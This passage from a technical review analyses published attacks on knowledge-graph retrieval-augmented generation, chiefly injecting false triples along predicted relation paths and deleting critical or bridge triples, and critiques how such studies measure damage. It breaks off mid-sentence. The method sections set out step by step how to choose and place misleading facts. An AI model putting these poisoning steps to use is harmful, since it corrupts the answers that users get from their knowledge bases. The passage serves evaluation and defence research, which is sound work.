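Almost any change to a graph may do some harm, so a sound test compares the attack with random edits of the same size. Zhao and colleagues made random edits by taking triples that involve the topic entity and replacing the entity at the other end, with the attack's limit of 20 added triples per question. They describe the resulting losses as marginal, which is true in most cases but not all. On ComplexWebQuestions, random edits lowered RoG's Hit score from 64.9% to 56.4%, about half as much as the attack, which lowered it to 48.0%.

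Random edits should also match the attack in location. *Don't Worry About Quality* found that errors near a question's entities generally do more harm than scattered ones, so comparing against scattered edits would make almost any attack seem well designed. The random edits by Zhao and colleagues at least involve the topic entity.

The control should differ from the attack in only one respect. In the main results of Tang and colleagues, random deletion left the average answer F1 of a system using Llama 3 unchanged at 30.8, while their strongest attack lowered it to 13.9. But that attack also reworded the question, and rewording alone lowered the score to 14.7, so deleting triples accounts for 0.8 points of the drop. In a separate, fairer comparison, they deleted equal numbers of random and chosen triples, and deleting the chosen ones did more harm.

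In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of deletion by subtracting each question's score with incomplete evidence from its score with complete evidence. When they removed 30% of the triples from the evidence given to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, F1 fell by 11.1 points if the triples were chosen at random and by 21.3 points if they were the ones nearest the answer. About half of the larger drop would therefore be expected from removing the same amount of evidence at random.

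Testing at several edit budgets shows whether damage grows steadily or occurs within the first few edits. Zhao and colleagues found little further effect beyond four triples per target answer. Wang and colleagues removed 10%, 30% and 50% of the evidence. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark for corrupted document collections, uses three levels of severity with the same retriever and prompt. A single large budget can hide differences between systems if it makes all of them fail.

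Language models do not always give the same answer twice, so tests need repeated runs. In He's study, a restart alone changed the outcome of 8 of 72 questions between batches. The study's paired test could detect a gain of as few as five questions, so a restart's effect could have been mistaken for the attack's. To avoid this, He asked each question three times and ran attack and control in the same batch wherever a restart could affect the comparison. Zhou and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all answers to each question kept together, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

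Refusals should be counted separately. Suppose a system refuses 70 of 100 attacked questions, answers 20 correctly and gives the attacker's target answer for 10. Its attack success rate is only 10%. Its accuracy is 67% on the questions it answered but 20% on all 100, and only the 20% allows a fair comparison with a system that refuses less often. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) reports abstentions and correct answers separately.

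However, not every refusal should count as a failure. *RARE* (2025), a framework for testing robustness, counts refusal as correct when neither the model's own knowledge nor the retrieved evidence supplies the answer. If an attacker deletes a critical fact, "I don't know" may be the best available answer. The attack has still made the system less useful, so the results should include the number of refusals.

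Finally, the test should score questions that the system answered correctly before the edit. In the replay illustration, the system already answered 20 of the 100 questions incorrectly on the clean graph. If the attack produced 45 target answers, as in the earlier example, up to 20 of them could have replaced other wrong answers, and only 25 are certain to have replaced correct ones. Scoring the 80 initially correct questions separately shows how many correct answers the attack replaced.

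Zhou and colleagues apply a related rule. Their "misleading rate" covers only questions that the model answered correctly without any documents, and they note that it differs from a drop in accuracy. The rule suits their subject, which is how often a model abandons a correct answer of its own. For KG-RAG, correctness on the clean graph is a better criterion, because Zhou and colleagues' rule excludes the questions for which the model depends on the graph, including every question about *The Grey Ferry*.

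That criterion gives each system a different set of questions, so comparing systems requires using only the questions that all of them answered correctly. Some of the initial correct answers will also have been lucky, and a few of these would become wrong on a second run even without an attack, so the experimenter needs to run the clean graph twice to count them.

### Two traps in exact-match scores

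On WebQSP, the attack by Zhao and colleagues lowered RoG's exact match from 45.76% to 8.85%. They divide the fall by the starting value and conclude that the attack corrupted about 81% of the questions RoG had originally answered correctly. However, a fall in an average is a net change. If L is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and G the share that go from wrong to right, then

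fall in exact match = L − G

Here L − G is 36.91 points. G is at most 8.85, because only 8.85% of the questions were answered correctly after the attack. L is therefore between 36.91 and 45.76, so between 81% and 100% of the originally correct answers flipped. The published 81% is a minimum, but it may well be close to the true figure, since injecting false triples should rarely turn a wrong answer into an exactly right one.

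The same calculation is much less informative when the fall is small. GCR's exact match fell from 44.29% to 34.52%, a relative fall of 22%. These averages are consistent with anywhere from 22% to 100% of its correct answers becoming wrong. The upper end is far-fetched, but only a question-by-question comparison can rule it out.

He made such a comparison for questions that the attack had not targeted. Of 150 observations, 13 went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 4 percentage points. If the attack had no effect, each of these 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and 13 or more would be from right to wrong about 13% of the time. He treated the result as inconclusive.

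Edits can also produce large, systematic gains. When Wang and colleagues removed triples that touched the question's entities but not the answer, the F1 score of NSM, an older trained system, rose by 24.1 points. They suggest the removed triples had been a distraction. An edit that helps on some questions and harms others can leave the average score almost unchanged.

Metrics can also mislead on questions with several correct answers, which make up nearly half of WebQSP. Suppose people in Vestria speak three languages and a system lists all three. After an injection, it lists those three and a false one. Hit and recall stay at 1, precision falls to 0.75 and F1 to 0.86, but exact match falls from 1 to 0, as it would if the system had lost all three correct languages.

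Something like this happened to RoG on WebQSP. While exact match collapsed, Hit fell only from 85.9% to 75.6% and recall from 76.1% to 63.9%. Precision fell much further, from 74.0% to 34.2%. RoG kept most of its correct answers but surrounded them with wrong ones. (An added answer ruins exact match on single-answer questions too, so leaving out the multi-answer questions would not fully solve the problem.)

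Hit has the opposite fault, since a list of one correct answer and nine false ones still scores 1, even though a user could not tell which answer to trust. RoG's Hits@1, which depends only on the first answer, fell from 79.6% to 48.5%.

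## Injecting false facts

An attacker who can only add triples has to leave the correct answer in the graph, so they try to put a wrong answer where the system will look for the right one. In the toy graph, adding the single triple (Halmer, located_in, Corvia) is enough to mislead a system about the country where *The Grey Ferry* was filmed, because the path (filmed_in, located_in) then leads to Corvia as well as to Vestria. The first triple in the false path is true, and both paths use the same relations in the same order, so a retriever that selects by relation path will return both.

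The false triple can also sit at the start of the path. Adding (The Grey Ferry, filmed_in, Port Essel) leads to Corvia too, because the graph already contains the true statement that Port Essel is in Corvia. This triple doesn't mention the wrong answer, so a person who checked every new statement about Corvia would miss it. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example with a real film, *Manchester by the Sea*. One added link between Manchester and England leads a system to give the United Kingdom as the filming location.

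A false fact of the wrong type is much less likely to work. Suppose the attacker adds (Halmer, located_in, Ida Moren). RoG's search would also return this path, since it follows relations without checking the type of entity at the end. But the answer should be a country, and Ida Moren is a film director. Zhao and colleagues expect a language model to use what it already knows to reject such an answer, even if it is retrieved. They therefore chose target answers of the right type, but did not test wrong-type targets to see how much the choice matters.

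### Choosing the triples

Zhao and colleagues add false triples directly to the graph, which lets the attacker choose exactly which path each false fact completes. In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead poison the graph through its source text.

The attack starts from the question alone. GPT-4 suggests answers meant to be wrong but plausible, and a fuzzy text match finds the graph entities with the closest names. Some suggestions have no counterpart in the graph, so Zhao and colleagues repeat the process over several rounds to get five target answers per question. The attacker doesn't know the correct answers, so can't be sure that all five targets are wrong. About 12% of WebQSP questions have ten or more correct answers, and GPT-4 could easily suggest one of them by accident. This would reduce the measured damage while raising the count of target answers.

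Next, the attacker predicts which relation paths a system would follow. Zhao and colleagues use the fine-tuned planning model from RoG for this, because a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 often doesn't know how a particular graph names and arranges its relations. The planner writes a path one relation at a time, so for a path w = (r₁, r₂, …, rₗ) and a question q,

P(w | q) = P(r₁ | q) · P(r₂ | q, r₁) · … · P(rₗ | q, r₁, …, rₗ₋₁)

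Finally, the attack completes each path with a false last step. It follows every relation except the last from the topic entity, and attaches a target answer to whatever entity it reaches:

injected triple = (entity reached, last relation, target answer)

With the path (filmed_in, located_in) and the target Corvia, filmed_in leads to Halmer, so the attack adds the false triple (Halmer, located_in, Corvia). If the path has only one relation, the false triple starts from the topic entity itself. Nearly two thirds of WebQSP questions need only one hop, so for many of them the attack amounts to listing wrong answers next to the right one.

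Zhao and colleagues aim for four triples per target answer, but the graph may have too few places to attach them. *The Grey Ferry* has a single filming location, so this path yields only one triple for Corvia. To reach four, the attack connects the topic entity to the target through a randomly chosen entity. In the toy graph, this could produce (The Grey Ferry, filmed_in, Ida Moren) and (Ida Moren, located_in, Corvia). The path still ends at a country, but Ida Moren makes no sense as a filming location. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of their triples came from this fallback.

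The attack deletes nothing and introduces no new entities or relations. It adds at most 20 triples per question, four for each of the five targets, which is less than 0.5% of the average extract of about 4,200 triples. This percentage is a poor guide to what the retriever encounters, because a question with one correct answer may have a single true triple at the end of its path, and the attack can add several false ones alongside it.

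### Results for four systems

Zhao and colleagues attacked every question in both test sets. GCR and SubgraphRAG used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the final answers, while RoG and G-Retriever used the models from their original versions. As a control, the researchers added 20 random triples around each question's topic entity. They left G-Retriever out of the CWQ test because processing the data would have taken over 100 hours.

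The scores below are percentages.

| System and test set | F1, clean | F1, random edits | F1, attack | Exact match, clean | Exact match, random edits | Exact match, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 70.34 | 67.38 | 38.06 | 45.76 | 40.91 | 8.85 |
| GCR, WebQSP | 71.07 | 70.11 | 63.94 | 44.29 | 43.98 | 34.52 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 66.94 | 66.06 | 50.22 | 51.29 | 49.69 | 27.52 |
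| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 52.39 | 52.20 | 46.31 | 31.88 | 31.63 | 25.86 |
| RoG, CWQ | 54.86 | 49.83 | 36.45 | 47.18 | 42.91 | 26.71 |
| GCR, CWQ | 52.31 | 50.02 | 46.93 | 36.82 | 35.15 | 31.44 |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 49.74 | 47.38 | 41.82 | 41.57 | 39.51 | 32.91 |

The attack did more damage than random edits in every row. On WebQSP, random edits lowered RoG's F1 by 3 points, while the attack lowered it by 32. For all four systems on that test set, the F1 loss from random edits was at most 13% of the loss from the attack.

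The gap is much narrower on CWQ, where random triples caused 27% as much F1 loss as the attack for RoG, 30% for SubgraphRAG and 43% for GCR. GCR lost 5.4 points to the attack and 2.3 to random triples, so the attack's careful design accounted for about 3 points of the loss.

On both test sets, the random edits used as a control rarely name an answer of the right type and don't follow the predicted relation paths, so comparing them with the attack can't show which difference matters more. Separating the two would require running the attack with plausible answers on random relations, and again with random answers on the predicted paths. Without those runs, the results support the method as a whole but not any individual step.

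Zhao and colleagues conclude that false facts harm the systems more on WebQSP than on CWQ, partly because CWQ is harder, so the systems have less accuracy to lose there. This holds for RoG and SubgraphRAG, but GCR lost 10% of its F1 score on both test sets, and G-Retriever was tested on only one. CWQ questions also tend to combine several conditions, so a false fact that satisfies one may fail another. This could protect a system whatever its starting accuracy.

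The differences between systems are harder to explain than the differences between test sets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GCR is robust because a general-purpose model makes the final choice, whereas RoG depends on a model trained specifically on the graph. But SubgraphRAG used the same general-purpose model as GCR and lost 25% of its F1 score on WebQSP, while GCR lost 10%, so the generator can't be the whole explanation. SubgraphRAG and GCR retrieve different amounts of evidence and present it differently, and end-to-end scores can't separate these effects.

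G-Retriever lost 12%, and Zhao and colleagues propose that the attack is harder to control when the retrieved subgraph reaches the language model as a vector. Di Francesco and colleagues later found that this vector carries almost no information about the particular graph, which makes the explanation doubtful. G-Retriever also passes on a much smaller piece of the graph than SubgraphRAG, which may simply leave less room for false triples. Its low starting score is another reason not to call it robust, and after the attack it still had a lower F1 score than SubgraphRAG.

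### Wrong answers added, right answers kept

Zhao and colleagues formally define the attacker's goal as an output without the correct answer. By that standard, the attack usually failed. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in the output fell by only 4 to 10 percentage points on WebQSP, depending on the system, and by 5 to 17 on CWQ.

SubgraphRAG, like RoG, mostly kept its correct answers and added wrong ones. Its precision on WebQSP fell from 74% to 55%, while recall fell only from 68% to 62%. This pattern is expected when the true triples stay in the graph. In the Michelle Bachelet case, RoG's answer changed from Spanish to a list headed by Italian. The retriever returned seven paths after the injection. One led through Chile to Spanish, and five others led through Chile to languages the attacker had attached to it. The seventh combined a false triple giving Bachelet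 German nationality with a true one listing German as a language of Germany.

RoG did not repeat everything it retrieved. The paths also led to Portuguese and Dutch, and neither appeared in its answer.

The scores for target answers show how often the attacker got a chosen answer into the output, and how prominently. Zhao and colleagues did not include the plain attack success rate in this set of scores, but the others imply a minimum. If a target comes first in the list, the question contributes 1 to the sum behind A-MRR. If a target appears anywhere lower, the question contributes at most 1/2. The attack success rate is therefore at least

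A-H@1 + 2 × (A-MRR − A-H@1)

For RoG on WebQSP, that is 42.75 + 2 × 13.59, or about 70% of questions.

| System and test set | Target answer first (A-H@1) | Average share of targets in the list (A-Precision) | A-MRR | Implied minimum attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 42.75 | 49.66 | 56.34 | 70 |
| RoG, CWQ | 43.19 | 46.10 | 48.12 | 53 |
| GCR, WebQSP | 14.43 | 13.52 | 18.11 | 22 |
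| GCR, CWQ | 19.09 | 18.41 | 21.51 | 24 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 18.86 | 27.02 | 26.61 | 34 |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 29.00 | 30.30 | 31.11 | 33 |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 15.01 | 12.96 | 16.58 | 18 |

GCR and SubgraphRAG gave targets more prominence on CWQ than on WebQSP, even though their exact-match scores fell less on CWQ. Zhao and colleagues note the contrast but don't explain it. It is probably because the systems were already making more mistakes on CWQ. SubgraphRAG put a target first for 29% of CWQ questions, but the share with a correct first answer fell by only 7.6 points, from 53.9% to 46.3%. Unless many wrong first answers became right at the same time, SubgraphRAG must already have been getting most of the questions in that 29% wrong, equal to about 21% of all CWQ questions. On WebQSP, it put a target first for 19% of questions, and the equivalent figure is about 8% of all questions.

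Zhao and colleagues take these scores as confirmation that the attack, rather than the models' own mistakes, caused the damage. The comparison with random edits is better evidence for that, because they did not publish how many of the target answers the systems gave on the clean graph.

### Beyond four triples per target

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of triples per target answer for RoG and GCR. More triples generally did more harm, up to four per target. Beyond that, accuracy and the target-answer scores stayed largely stable.

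Their explanation is that RoG already fails to give most exactly correct answers at four triples, so its score can't fall much further. This accounts for RoG's exact match, which had fallen to 9%, but not for its F1 score of 38. It also doesn't account for GCR, which still answered about a third of WebQSP questions exactly right. A more general reason may be that the extra triples only add new routes to the same five wrong answers. Once the system has found one route to Corvia, a fifth route doesn't add another answer for the generator to list.

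The experiment kept the number of targets fixed at five, so four triples per target means up to 20 false triples for one question. Even at one triple per target, the attack would add five. The curve therefore doesn't show how much damage a single false triple does on average, which is the case in the toy example. An attacker who wanted one particular wrong answer would care most about that case, and would not want four other wrong answers competing with it.

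### Limits of the experiment

The edits went into the small extract that accompanies each question, not into a copy of Freebase shared by all the questions. This may not matter much for RoG and GCR, because both start at the topic entity and follow its links, and the extract contains everything within a set distance of that entity. It would matter more for a retriever that searches a whole graph for similar text, where 20 false triples would compete with about 126 million true ones.

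Separate extracts also prevent the edits for one question from affecting any other. In a shared graph, attacking all of WebQSP could add as many as 32,560 triples. Someone who asked about Chile's trade might then retrieve false statements about its languages, and two attacks on the same entity might reinforce or dilute each other. Zhao and colleagues could not observe these effects, so their results don't show how much an injection harms the answers to other questions or how easily an unrelated question would expose the injection.

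RoG's losses are probably close to the worst case for that system. The attack used RoG's own planner to place the false triples, so they lay on paths that RoG was likely to follow. Because the training and test questions overlap, the planner had also probably been trained on versions of many of the attacked questions. A planner that an attacker built independently and tested on unfamiliar questions might predict RoG's paths less well.

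Zhao and colleagues argue that their edits are hard to detect, but they ran no detector on the edited graphs. Although reusing existing entities and relations is a sensible precaution, a rule that filming locations must be places would remove many of the triples with random bridges.

Some percentages in the preprint also disagree with its own table. In the text, Zhao and colleagues put SubgraphRAG's relative fall in exact match at 65% on WebQSP and 34% on CWQ. The falls calculated from the table's scores are 46% and 21%, and another passage of the text also gives 46% for WebQSP. The table lists G-Retriever's relative fall in Hits@1 as 10%, but a drop from 64.47 to 59.58 is 7.6%. The scores are safer to rely on than the percentages. Zhao and colleagues posted the preprint in July 2025, and He cites a 2026 version in the journal *Information Fusion*. All the scores here come from the preprint.

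### AURA: a graph poisoned by its owner

Evidence from a very different setting suggests that injection can do far more damage when there is no real limit on the number of edits. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *MissDiag*) describes AURA, a system that protects a company's knowledge graph from theft. The owner plants false facts throughout the graph and attaches an encrypted tag to every entity and link. Authorised users have a key that identifies the false ones, so their software can remove them before any evidence reaches the language model. A thief without the key gets true and false facts mixed together.

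AURA first looks for the smallest set of entities that touches every link in the graph, or an approximation of it if the graph is large. In the toy graph, Halmer, Ida Moren and Port Essel are enough. The system then prepares two kinds of false fact for each chosen entity. A link-prediction model, which estimates how likely a missing link is to be true, proposes false links between existing entities, such as one naming Martin Scorsese as the director of *Titanic*. A language model invents new entities, and each one gets a copy of all the real entity's links. For example, an invented film called *Sinking of the Lusitania* gets James Cameron as its director.

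AURA then tests each candidate by asking a set of questions with and without it. It converts both answers into embeddings and measures the distance between them:

score = average over the questions of ‖embedding(answer without the candidate) − embedding(answer with it)‖

For each chosen entity, the candidate with the highest score goes into the graph.

Wang and colleagues tested the result on four graphs with four language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Between 94.3% and 95.6% of the answers that had been correct with the original graph became wrong. The evidence for every question included at least one false item. On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose slightly with path length, from 94.7% for one-hop questions to 95.8% for three-hop ones. Microsoft's GraphRAG did only a little better, losing 92% to 93% of its correct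 answers.

The test counts an answer as wrong if GPT-4o judges that its meaning differs from that of the original answer, so partly correct answers can count as wrong. Of the wrong answers on MetaQA, 56.6% still contained the correct fact alongside something false, 24.7% were entirely incorrect, and 18.7% were refusals. In one published example of a mixed answer, the system listed a film's genres as drama and thriller before the false facts were added, and included comedy afterwards. If the same proportions apply to GPT-4o's results, about 54% of the originally correct answers became mixtures and 23% became entirely false. As in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, adding false facts mostly introduced errors into correct answers without removing the correct facts.

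The conditions also favoured the false facts in several ways:

- The number of injected triples was enormous. Wang and colleagues describe their changes as minimal, but they added 252,145 false triples to MetaQA's 134,741 true ones, so nearly two thirds of the resulting graph was false.
- The main system did no ranking. It retrieved everything relevant around an entity instead of a limited number of the best matches, so a false link on that entity was almost bound to come back.
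- The prompt told the language model to treat the retrieved facts as its only source of truth. The model sometimes picked the right one of two conflicting facts anyway, but the instruction discouraged it from using its own knowledge.

The first of these conditions is easy to miss in the phrase "one adulterant per entity", because an invented entity counts as one adulterant but brings a full set of copied links with it. If AURA chose an invented entity every time, there would be between one and two times as many false triples as true ones, because every true link touches one or two of the chosen entities. The actual ratio on MetaQA was 1.87.

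Selecting the most harmful candidates made only a modest difference. When Wang and colleagues picked candidates at random from the same pool, the share of correct answers lost was 10% to 15% lower but still above 80%. Random edits did far less harm in the study by Zhao and colleagues, but those edits could name any entity, while every candidate in AURA's pool was designed to be plausible. This comparison is consistent with the idea that false facts need to be of a believable type, but doesn't establish it, because AURA also added vastly more of them.

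In both studies, further false facts added little once the evidence for a question already contained a contradiction. Increasing the number of planted items from one to four per chosen entity brought AURA only marginal gains, and Zhao and colleagues found little benefit beyond four triples per target.

AURA's false facts were also hard to remove, at least with standard tools. On MetaQA, a detector that looks for unusual patterns of links found 4.1% of them, and one that looks for inconsistent meanings found 3.3%. Wang and colleagues then gave the thief an unrealistic advantage, a link-scoring model trained on the original, uncontaminated graph. Filtering with this model removed 19.8% of the false triples and reduced the share of correct answers lost from 94.7% to 82.3%. About 202,000 false triples remained, roughly three for every two true ones in the original graph.

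## Deleting or replacing the facts an answer depends on

Unlike injection, deletion can remove the correct answer from the graph. Deleting (Halmer, located_in, Vestria) from the toy graph leaves no path from *The Grey Ferry* to Vestria. A deletion does less harm if the graph holds the same information elsewhere and the system can find it there.

There is much less evidence on targeted deletion than on injection. Zhao and colleagues tested injection on four systems, with two test sets and a random control. The closest equivalent for deletion is an attack by Tang and colleagues, who tested it on its own with one dataset. Most other numbers come from researchers who removed facts to imitate an incomplete graph or attacked systems in which no language model writes the answer.

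### Critical facts and spare routes

A critical fact is a true triple whose removal cuts the main route, or every usable route, from the question to its correct answer. The toy question about where the crew shot *The Grey Ferry* has two critical facts: (The Grey Ferry, filmed_in, Halmer) and (Halmer, located_in, Vestria). The answer depends on both, so deleting either one cuts the route.

Suppose the crew also filmed in Lorn, another town in Vestria. The graph gains (The Grey Ferry, filmed_in, Lorn) and (Lorn, located_in, Vestria). Deleting Halmer's location now does little harm, because the relation path (filmed_in, located_in) still reaches Vestria through Lorn. The attacker has to delete a triple on each route. If an answer has n usable routes with no triple in common, blocking all of them takes at least n deletions.

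Deleting an unrelated fact, such as (Ida Moren, born_in, Port Essel), leaves both routes intact. It might even help by breaking the director's path to Corvia.

A spare route helps only if the system can use it. Suppose that, instead of Lorn, the graph has (Halmer, in_county, Norrick) and (Norrick, located_in, Vestria). A person would see that Halmer is in Vestria, but this route takes three hops from the film. GCR's tree of two-hop paths therefore leaves it out, and RoG follows it only if one of its three plans is (filmed_in, in_county, located_in). The same triple can be critical for one system and redundant for another, and an attacker who sees only the graph can't be sure which.

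When no usable route is left, there are three possible outcomes:

- The system gives no answer.
- The language model gives the correct answer from parametric knowledge.
- The system gives a wrong answer based on what remains. This could be Corvia, or Halmer, which is a filming location but not a country.

Language models sometimes answer correctly without the required evidence, but how often depends heavily on the questions. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) found that models without this evidence still answered 58% of one set of document questions correctly, 35% of another and none of a third.

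### Removing one triple from a path

*Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares deleting scattered facts with deleting facts on the path to an answer. It tests RoG, G-Retriever and ToG, a system in which a language model explores the graph step by step and keeps the most promising paths.

The scattered deletions removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the triples at random. The other deletions removed one random triple per question, taken from a randomly chosen shortest path between the question's topic entity and its answers. Accuracy in the table is the average percentage of a question's correct answers that appear in the output.

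| System and test set | Full graph | 20% removed at random | One triple removed from a shortest path | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 76.75 | 72.15 | 65.43 | 50.46 |
| ToG, WebQSP | 44.19 | 41.61 | 38.25 | 34.63 |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 53.43 | 50.88 | 49.36 | 29.72 |
| RoG, CWQ | 57.49 | 53.23 | 52.95 | 35.40 |
| ToG, CWQ | 48.94 | 46.14 | 44.56 | 34.39 |
| G-Retriever, CWQ | 35.39 | 33.78 | 33.56 | 14.86 |

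Removing one triple from a shortest path did more harm than removing a fifth of the graph, which would be about 840 triples in an extract of 4,200. The difference is clear on WebQSP but almost disappears on CWQ for RoG and G-Retriever. Longer paths probably explain part of this. If an answer depends on a single path of h triples, removing 20% of the graph at random breaks the path with probability

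1 − 0.8ʰ

The chance that random deletion removes at least one triple from the path to an answer is 20% for a path of one triple, 36% for two and 49% for three. Random deletion is therefore more likely to break a path on CWQ, where the paths tend to be longer.

The last column shows how much each system gained from the intact graph. Retrieval raised RoG's accuracy on WebQSP by 26.3 points, and the single deletion removed 11.3 of those points, or 43% of the gain. ToG lost 62% of its gain and G-Retriever lost 17%. All three systems were still more accurate with the damaged graph than with no graph.

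*Generate-on-Graph* (2024) reports the opposite for ToG, which did worse with an incomplete graph than the language model did alone. About 70% of ToG's correct answers came directly from the paths it explored, and under 10% from combining those paths with the model's own knowledge, so it had little else to rely on when facts were missing. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the deletions differed. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* reuses the *Generate-on-Graph* procedure and describes it as deleting each critical triple with a fixed probability, so one question may lose several triples and another none.

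None of these researchers was imitating an attacker, but their results are relevant to attacks. Zhou and colleagues searched for the shortest paths and deleted a random triple from them, whereas an attacker who knows the answer could run the same search and delete the most harmful one. The average damage in their study is therefore closer to the minimum such an attacker could do than to the maximum. Zhou and colleagues also deleted only one triple per question, which often left other answers, or other paths to the same answer, intact. If a question has ten correct answers, cutting off one can lower accuracy by at most 10 points.

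The systems often failed even when the graph still contained another path to the answer. One WebQSP question asks which country Justin Bieber was born in. After the researchers removed the triple giving his nationality as Canadian, the graph still recorded that he was born in London, Ontario, and that London is in Canada. All three systems failed anyway. RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario", which are correct birthplaces but not countries. The systems also failed on a question about Nigeria's time zone, although the graph still gave the time zone of one of its regions. An attacker who deletes the direct fact may not need to find and delete every other path.

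### A benchmark that always leaves a spare route

Some of the facts deleted in the 2025 study could not be worked out from the rest of the graph, so a wrong answer didn't necessarily reflect poor reasoning. The same group addressed this with a benchmark called BRINK, which Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*

They built it in three steps:

1. A program searches a graph for logical rules, such as "if X has parent Z and Z has child Y, then X has sibling Y".
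2. For each rule, the researchers remove triples that it predicts and keep the triples it needs for the prediction.
3. GPT-4 writes a question about each removed triple.

They removed 1,830 triples from an artificial graph of family relationships, 5,904 from an extract of Freebase called FB15k-237, and 32,101 from a version of Wikidata with about 20 million triples. They also replaced the names of entities with random numbers, which kept the language models from recognising them.

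The main measure concerns the "hard" answer, the one whose direct triple is missing. The hard hits rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the output includes that particular answer:

hard hits rate = questions with the hard answer / questions with any correct answer

The rate fell substantially for all six main systems on all three graphs. It fell less for RoG and GNN-RAG, which are both trained, than for systems that use a language model without further training. Training on the incomplete graph may have taught RoG and GNN-RAG some of the indirect routes.

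Zhou and colleagues also tested the system from *Generate-on-Graph*, which asks the language model to fill in missing facts. On the family graph, the share of questions with any correct answer fell only from 60% to 58%, but the hard hits rate fell from 0.96 to 0.28. Multiplying the two shows that the system gave the hard answer to about 58% of questions before the deletion and 16% afterwards. An attacker who wanted to hide one particular sibling would usually have succeeded, but a measure that accepts any correct answer would have shown almost no damage.

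On average, about 70% of the failures were retrieval failures, where the retrieved evidence included no alternative path to the answer. In the other 30%, the system retrieved such a path and still answered incorrectly. One retrieval failure involved a question about the source of some mortgage figures for New York City. The graph linked the city to Manhattan, and Manhattan to the US housing department, which was the correct source. The retriever returned neither link, and the system answered "Pace University".

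BRINK may be too strict about what counts as a failure. It accepted rules with a confidence as low as 0.3, meaning that a rule's prediction appeared in the graph in 30% of the cases where its conditions held. One rule infers the currency of a film's budget from the country associated with the film and the currency used in a place there. That gives the right answer for *Annie Hall* but isn't a safe inference for films in general. When the researchers checked that the questions were answerable, GPT-4o got at least 90% right on each graph, but it was given the rule along with the path. The systems under test had to work out the rule themselves.

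BRINK tests an unusually mild form of deletion, because it always leaves another path to the answer in the graph. An attacker trying to suppress the answer could delete that path too.

### Facts close to the answer

Losing the triples nearest the answer did the most damage to other systems as well as to the Qwen model that Wang and colleagues tested in MissDiag. Across 13 systems and 1,050 questions, removing the nearest 30% lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points, and in every system the drop was larger than with random removal. The difference was sometimes small. MindMap, which prompts a language model with parts of the graph, lost 12.7 points when the nearest triples were missing and 10.1 when random ones were.

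Removing the triples nearest the answer did more damage when the evidence graph was small. Averaged over four language models that read the triples directly, scores fell by 26.7 points with small graphs and 7.4 with large ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that small graphs offer fewer alternative routes to the answer, which is likely but unconfirmed because they didn't count the routes. *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025) tested a system that divides a graph among several agents, and also found that accuracy fell steadily as more of the paths supporting an answer were removed.

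### Cutting links between documents

Most of the deletions in these tests require knowing the correct answer, but the attack by Tang and colleagues does not, because it chooses triples by their position between documents. Its main target, KG2RAG, uses a graph extracted from text, with each triple linked to its source passage. For each question, KG2RAG retrieves ten passages, collects their triples, follows links from those triples to more passages, and gives the language model at most ten passages.

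The attack looks for bridge triples, which connect the central entities of two documents. For example, if one document describes the film *The Grey Ferry* and another describes Halmer, the triple (The Grey Ferry, filmed_in, Halmer) is a bridge. It can lead the system from the page about the film to the page that says where Halmer is. The attack picks its 5% at random from the bridge triples and, if there are too few, adds other triples to reach 5%.

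Tang and colleagues tested the deletion of chosen triples, with no other edits, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. The system used Llama 3 8B and the BGE retriever. The deletions lowered answer F1 from 0.558 to 0.528, while deleting the same share of triples at random lowered it only to 0.553. The choice of triples clearly mattered, but the loss of 0.030 was modest.

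Deletions harmed retrieval more when the attacker also reworded the question. The table shows the F1 score for retrieving the facts that support the answer.

| Question | Without cuts | With cuts | Loss from the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.383 | 0.370 | 0.013 |
| Reworded using the retriever's rankings | 0.379 | 0.313 | 0.066 |
| Reworded using the retriever's gradients | 0.335 | 0.318 | 0.017 |

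Tang and colleagues suggest, as "one plausible explanation", that the loss in the second row is large because the graph helps recover from a poor initial search. In the toy case, a reworded question might retrieve the page about the film but miss the page about Halmer, and the bridge between them would be gone.

This explanation fits the table, but their other results raise some doubt about how general it is. They tested the same type of rewording, without cuts, on nine combinations of dataset and retriever with Llama 3. Retrieval stayed nearly intact only on HotpotQA with BGE. In the other eight, the score fell by 2.6 to 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. It also fell by 3.2 points on HotpotQA with BGE when a Qwen model replaced Llama 3. If the graph regularly made up for mild rewording, it should have done so in more of these cases. The large interaction may therefore be specific to the one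 setting where they measured it.

There is broader evidence for a smaller effect. Adding cuts to the stronger, gradient-guided rewording lowered the retrieval score further in all 18 combinations of dataset, retriever and language model, by a little under 2 points on average. It also lowered the score by about 1 point in two other systems that select evidence from the graph differently.

The effect on answers is probably small largely because KG2RAG uses triples to find passages, and the language model reads the passages. Deleting a triple leaves its passage in the collection, so if the ordinary search finds that passage, the model still reads the supposedly deleted fact. In RoG or GCR, the triple itself is the evidence, so deleting it removes the fact. Bridge triples also aren't necessarily critical facts, since many of them connect documents unrelated to the answer. The 0.030 loss is therefore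 weak evidence of how a well-chosen deletion would affect a system that answers from a curated graph.

### Estimating which triple matters most

Research on graph embeddings has a more developed method for choosing deletions. An embedding model learns a list of numbers for each entity and relation, and uses them to predict missing links. To attack a prediction, researchers remove a triple from the training data, retrain the model, and check whether it still ranks the correct entity first. They look for the triple with the greatest influence:

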